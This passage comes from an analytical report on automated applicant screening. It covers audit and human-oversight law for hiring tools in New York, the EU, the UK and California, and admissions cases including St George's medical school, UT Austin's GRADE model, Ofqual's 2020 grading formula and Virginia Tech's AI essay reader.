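Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found that only 5% had posted an audit report. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that believes its managers treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right.

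The published results are favourable. Galdón-Clavell reports that 96% of the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. That figure may count individual ratios rather than audits, because only about 20 employers (5% of 391) posted audits, and no whole number out of 20 or so makes 96%. Either way, employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 public audits in 2025 and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias". The law requires comparisons by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability, so an audit that complied could miss the kinds of harm that Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege.

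Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that they had found at least 17 potential instances among the same companies.

### Whether the reviewer needs real power

Several laws go beyond audits and regulate the person who reviews the AI tool's decision. They differ in whether that person must be able to change the decision or only has to approve it.

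| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of a reviewer | Is a signature enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for hiring tools start on December 2, 2027 | Competence, training and authority to override | No |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | Real influence, or the decision counts as automated | No |
| UK data protection law | In force | "Meaningful human involvement", or the decision counts as automated | No |
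| California privacy rules | Duties for automated decisions start on January 1, 2027 | Understanding of the output, analysis of other information, authority to change the decision | No |
| Local Law 144 | In force | Nothing | A reviewer may take the tool outside the law |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI provisions in force since January 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable |

The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but Galdón-Clavell reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The Act's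 ban on most emotion recognition in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

As written, this requires that reviewers have real power, but the Act does not require anyone to look at every application. Even a reviewer with full authority may follow bad advice, as the laboratory experiments showed.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Under European regulators' guidance, token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule; the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data.

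Exceptions include decisions that are necessary to enter into a contract. The same guidance suggests that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may be able to use this exception to draw up a shortlist. The employer must then let applicants give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in. Rejected applicants will rarely use these rights if they don't know that software made the decision.

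In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. If courts apply this to hiring, the supplier of a screening tool could be responsible for its scores even if the employer formally makes the choice. Judge Lin reached a similar result in California on different legal grounds.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets employers make significant decisions by automation alone in more circumstances than before, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell applicants about the decision and give them a way to contest it and to reach a person. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and the ICO applied this test to the employers it contacted in 2025.

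Meaningful involvement takes a lot of time if it has to cover rejections. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the tool rejected 900. A recruiter who spent 20 seconds on each, as the unaided recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did, would need five hours, and a 20-second look probably isn't meaningful. At two minutes each, the review would take 30 hours and use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to have someone sign off on the rejections and call that a review, and a regulator can detect this only by examining how the work is done.

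California's privacy rules define human involvement most precisely. From January 1, 2027, a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the tool's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the employer must meet the duties for automated decisions, which include telling applicants about the tool. Separate Californian rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring and require employers to keep the related data for four years. Such records could settle who received a score, which Workday and the plaintiffs still dispute.

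Other states regulate the result and leave the process to the employer. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect or using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to Mills. Under rules like these, a manager's approval does not protect an employer whose tool discriminates, so the employer has a reason to give reviewers real power or to fix the tool. But the threat of liability depends on applicants being able to prove what the tool did.

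## University admissions: automated scoring of applicants

A university usually chooses a class together, so the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else gets in. Suppose a doctoral programme has one place in robotics and one in theory. Two robotics applicants score 92 and 90, and the best theory applicant scores 85. A tool that admits the two highest scorers will leave the theory place empty. Some employers have this problem too, but employers more often fill one vacancy at a time.

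Universities also have several aims, and people disagree about them. An applicant with top grades from an expensive school has achieved more than an applicant with slightly lower grades from a struggling school, but the second may show more promise. The university may want a diverse class, and it has interests of its own, such as fee income. Someone has to decide how much each aim counts before a tool can combine them in one score, and no one can work that out from past records.

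Outcomes also take years to appear. A tool built in 2026 to predict who graduates within six years could learn only from students who started by 2020, and they wrote their applications about three years before ChatGPT was released. Graduation is also an awkward target because finishing a degree depends partly on money, so the tool might favour applicants whose families can pay.

Staff decisions are available immediately and in large numbers. It is therefore tempting to build a tool that copies them.

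### St George's Hospital Medical School

From 1982 to 1986, St George's, a medical school in London, used a computer program to choose which applicants to interview. The vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, wrote it to save time and make selection more consistent. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate their decisions. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program and the human assessors both graded the applicants in 1979 and agreed 90% to 95% of the time. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors.

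The program discriminated because the assessors had. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Low scores were better, and a non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score, while being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier (2020), a senior lecturer at the school at the time, describes asking an administrator in November 1986 to run one application twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have led to an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which would not have. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined.

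Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex, which could mean 240 people over four years. The school later offered places to three of those it had turned down.

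Franglen's test measured how often the program agreed with the assessors, so it could not have exposed the program's bias against women and minority applicants. A program that treated them fairly would have agreed less often and scored worse.

Staff had other chances to stop the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When the administrator who ran it raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. The school's record also looked good from outside because 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But such percentages mean little without data on who applied. The commission recommended that the application form ask about racial origin so that schools could check.

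Returning the scoring to people would not have been enough to end the discrimination. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. Ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after the researchers allowed for qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. At St George's, the rules were written down, which gave the commission evidence that it could rarely get about human assessors.

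### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

GRADE was a statistical model that predicted whether the computer science department's committee would admit an applicant to its doctoral programme. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe how they trained it on 1,467 decisions from 2009 to 2012 and used it on 588 applicants in 2013. The model is a logistic regression:

chance of admission = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·x))

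Here x is the applicant's file turned into 427 numbers, and w is the set of weights the model learns for them. The training method drops numbers that add little to the prediction, and it gave nonzero weights to only 58 of the 427. The model's output was then converted to a score from 0 to 5, like the reviewers' scores.

One of the strongest predictors was how earlier applicants from the same university had fared. GRADE based this on an estimate of the form

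estimated admission rate = (a + admitted) ÷ (a + b + admitted + rejected)

where a and b set the starting value for a university with no history. Suppose a is 1 and b is 9, so that an unknown university starts at 10%. If the committee has admitted eight of 20 applicants from one university and none of 20 from another, their rates become 30% and 3%. A strong applicant from the second university starts well behind, and each new rejection lowers the rate for the next one.

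The score determined how closely the committee read each file.

| GRADE's score | Applicants | Committee's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Quick check |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Quick check |

A quick check took about a fifth as long as a full review. Reviewers looked for things the model could not process, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the recommenders, and did a full review if they disagreed with the score. Of the 440 files marked for a quick check, 78 got a full review, either for this reason or because the applicant was close to the cutoff.

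Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%. The estimate leaves out 150 full reviews that committee members did against the chair's instructions. At 20 minutes each, those reviews add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but predicting that every applicant would be rejected would have been correct for 84.4%. It was more useful for finding weak applications, and could identify about half of the applicants the committee rejected, with almost no mistakes. However, reviewers saw the scores before they decided, so the scores may have caused some of this agreement. The 2012 decisions would have been a cleaner test because the committee made them without seeing the scores, but the published accuracy figures are for 2013.

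The model also learned that applicants in machine learning and robotics were less likely to get in, which had little to do with their quality. Many strong people applied in those areas, and the department limited places by area. The committee set a separate admission line for each area, but the score that decided who got a full review seems to have already counted a popular field against the applicant.

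The model gave zero weight to applicants' gender, ethnicity and national origin when the researchers included them. The researchers concluded that the department's decisions rested on academic merit, but a zero weight only means that these details added little to the model's predictions beyond the rest of the file. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that GRADE might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that letters of recommendation often describe women differently. Nobody seems to have checked how scores differed between groups, so neither the charge of bias nor the department's defence has been proved.

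The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, but announced this only in December, after graduate students had criticised the system online. In a tweet preserved in the AI Incident Database, the department cited GRADE's potential to encode bias, while a university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that it had become too difficult to maintain.

### England's exam grades in 2020

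English universities make many of their offers conditional on A levels, the exams that students take at about 18. The government cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a formula that calculated grades also determined who met their offers. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exams regulator Ofqual, explains the method. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got and for a ranking of the students in each subject. The formula predicted the spread of grades at each school from its past results, adjusted that spread for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades in rank order.

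If 10% of students at a school usually get an A, 30% a B, 40% a C and 20% a D, and a new class of 20 is about as strong as earlier ones, then its top two students get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. The best student gets an A even if the teacher is sure they deserve an A*, the highest grade.

Ofqual had a good reason not to rely on teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, and some schools graded more generously than others. Exam boards lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised about 2% (Schools Week, 2020).

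In a trial on 2019 data, the formula came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects, but a university place can depend on one grade. The trial left out small classes and, as Ofqual acknowledges, assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly.

Ofqual knew that the formula would underrate some strong students at schools with weak past results. Its chair, Roger Taylor, estimated in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that this affected about 0.2% of grades, and said that Ofqual could not tell in advance which ones to change. Ofqual expected appeals to correct them. Students in very small classes received grades closer to their teachers' estimates because no formula could predict their results reliably, and this particularly helped private schools.

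Ofqual withdrew the grades within days because of the hostile public reaction. Students received their teachers' grades instead, unless the calculated grade was higher. According to UCAS (2020), the national admissions service, about 15,000 students whose first-choice university had rejected them now met its conditions. Times Higher Education's *Most applicants secure university places after A-level U-turn* (2020) reported that 13,050 of them had a place at their first or reserve choice by September 11.

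It is less clear that the reversal made admissions fairer. Only 7% of those 15,000 students came from the most disadvantaged areas. Taylor maintains that the formula gave private schools less of an advantage than teachers' grades did, and that it did not widen the gap in results between richer and poorer students. He was defending his own organisation, but the Office for Statistics Regulation also accepts in its outside review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), that gaps between groups did not widen. It criticises Ofqual and its counterparts in the rest of the UK for doing little human review of individual results before releasing them.

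Nobody can say how many of the lowered grades were wrong, because the students never sat the exams. Applying elsewhere was unlikely to help a student with a wrong grade, since every university received the same one. This was a more complete monoculture than any in hiring, although universities reduced its effect by accepting many students who had missed the grades in their offers.

### Scoring personal qualities in essays

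Application essays are meant to show qualities that grades don't. In *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, Lira, Gardner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could find these qualities. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 short essays and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and willingness to help others. The researchers trained models on these ratings, then used the models to score more than 300,000 applications from 2008 and 2009, each with an essay of about 150 words.

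The models reproduced the human ratings across demographic groups, and their scores helped to predict who would graduate within six years. By contrast, the only standard for St George's and GRADE was what staff had decided. The study does not prove that using the scores would help a university choose better students, because it did not change anyone's admission.

*Using AI in admissions 'more equitable and transparent'* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported "minimal bias", a finding that needs similar care. A model that matches human raters equally well for every group adds little bias of its own, but it still repeats any bias the raters had, as Franglen's program did.

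The essays also predate the AI tools that applicants now use for writing. ETS, an American testing organisation, found that its automated essay scorer gave AI-generated essays higher marks than human raters did, because polished language raised the score even when the argument was thin. If models that score essays for leadership have the same weakness, an applicant could get a good score by asking a chatbot for an essay about leadership.

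### An AI reader alongside a human one

In December 2023, Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* described the tool by Lira and colleagues as a long way from real use. Less than two years later, Virginia Tech, a US public university, introduced an AI essay reader built by a team led by Louis Hickman, one of Lira's co-authors. The Virginia Tech reader is a separate system, trained on past applicants' essays and the university's scoring guide.

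Virginia Tech received a record 57,622 first-year applications for 2025. Like many colleges, it has seen a large increase since it made standardised tests optional (Fortune, 2025). When tests are optional, colleges also lose a common way of sorting a large pool into groups for review. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims have explored using a trained model to sort applicants instead.

Until 2025, two people scored each of the four short essays in a Virginia Tech application, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Now one person and an AI score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, 2025).

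Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the AI as confirming the human score, and the university says that people make all admissions decisions. A person reads every essay, including those the AI marks down, which is an advantage over most of the screening tools that employers use. This arrangement should catch a tired reader's mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the AI learned from earlier readers, since the AI and the person may then agree on the wrong score.

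If every applicant in the 2025 pool had submitted four essays, having two people read each essay would have required about 461,000 readings. Replacing one reader with the AI, and adding a second person for 10% of essays, would reduce that to about 254,000. The 10% is an assumption, because the university's announcements do not give the real rate. They also don't state whether readers see the AI's score before choosing their own, which matters a great deal because people readily followed a tool's advice in the laboratory.

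In *AI may be scoring your college essay*, Gecker calls Virginia Tech one of many colleges that use AI in admissions. Virginia Tech's head of enrolment told Fortune that several other colleges had asked about its AI essay reader but were worried about a backlash.

### Which findings from hiring apply

The danger of copying past decisions clearly applies to both hiring and admissions, and St George's is better evidence of it than Amazon's résumé tool because real applicants lost interviews. The evidence on AI-written applications probably applies to admissions too, since essays are no harder to generate than the tailored letters on Freelancer.com, which stopped predicting good work once they became easy to produce.

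Reviewers who see a score first, as GRADE's did, are likely to rely on it too much. A physicist who heard the system's creators speak told Inside Higher Ed that knowing an algorithm had rejected an applicant would inevitably affect how he read the file. But academics who will supervise a doctoral student for years have good reason to read carefully, and the 78 full reviews suggest that some did.

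The gains from AI interviews are much harder to transfer to admissions. In the Philippines, part of the benefit may have come from reaching applicants before they took another job, but universities mostly work to fixed dates. The finding that recruiters made worse hires when they overruled a test is also a weak guide, because hires were judged by how long they stayed in simple service jobs. An admissions officer who overrules a score may be pursuing an aim that the score leaves out.

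Selective labels may be less of an obstacle in admissions. Many applicants whom one university rejects enroll at another, so researchers can find out whether they graduated, although a degree from a different university is not quite the same outcome.

No study appears to have compared how students admitted with and without automated scoring went on to perform. GRADE ran for seven years without a published comparison. Virginia Tech could make one by having two people read the essays of a random sample of applicants, as before, and checking how often the admission decision would have changed. The four short essays are only part of an application, so few decisions would change and the sample would have to be large. The university would then have to wait several years to see how the students did, and decide whether to measure that by grades, graduation or something else.
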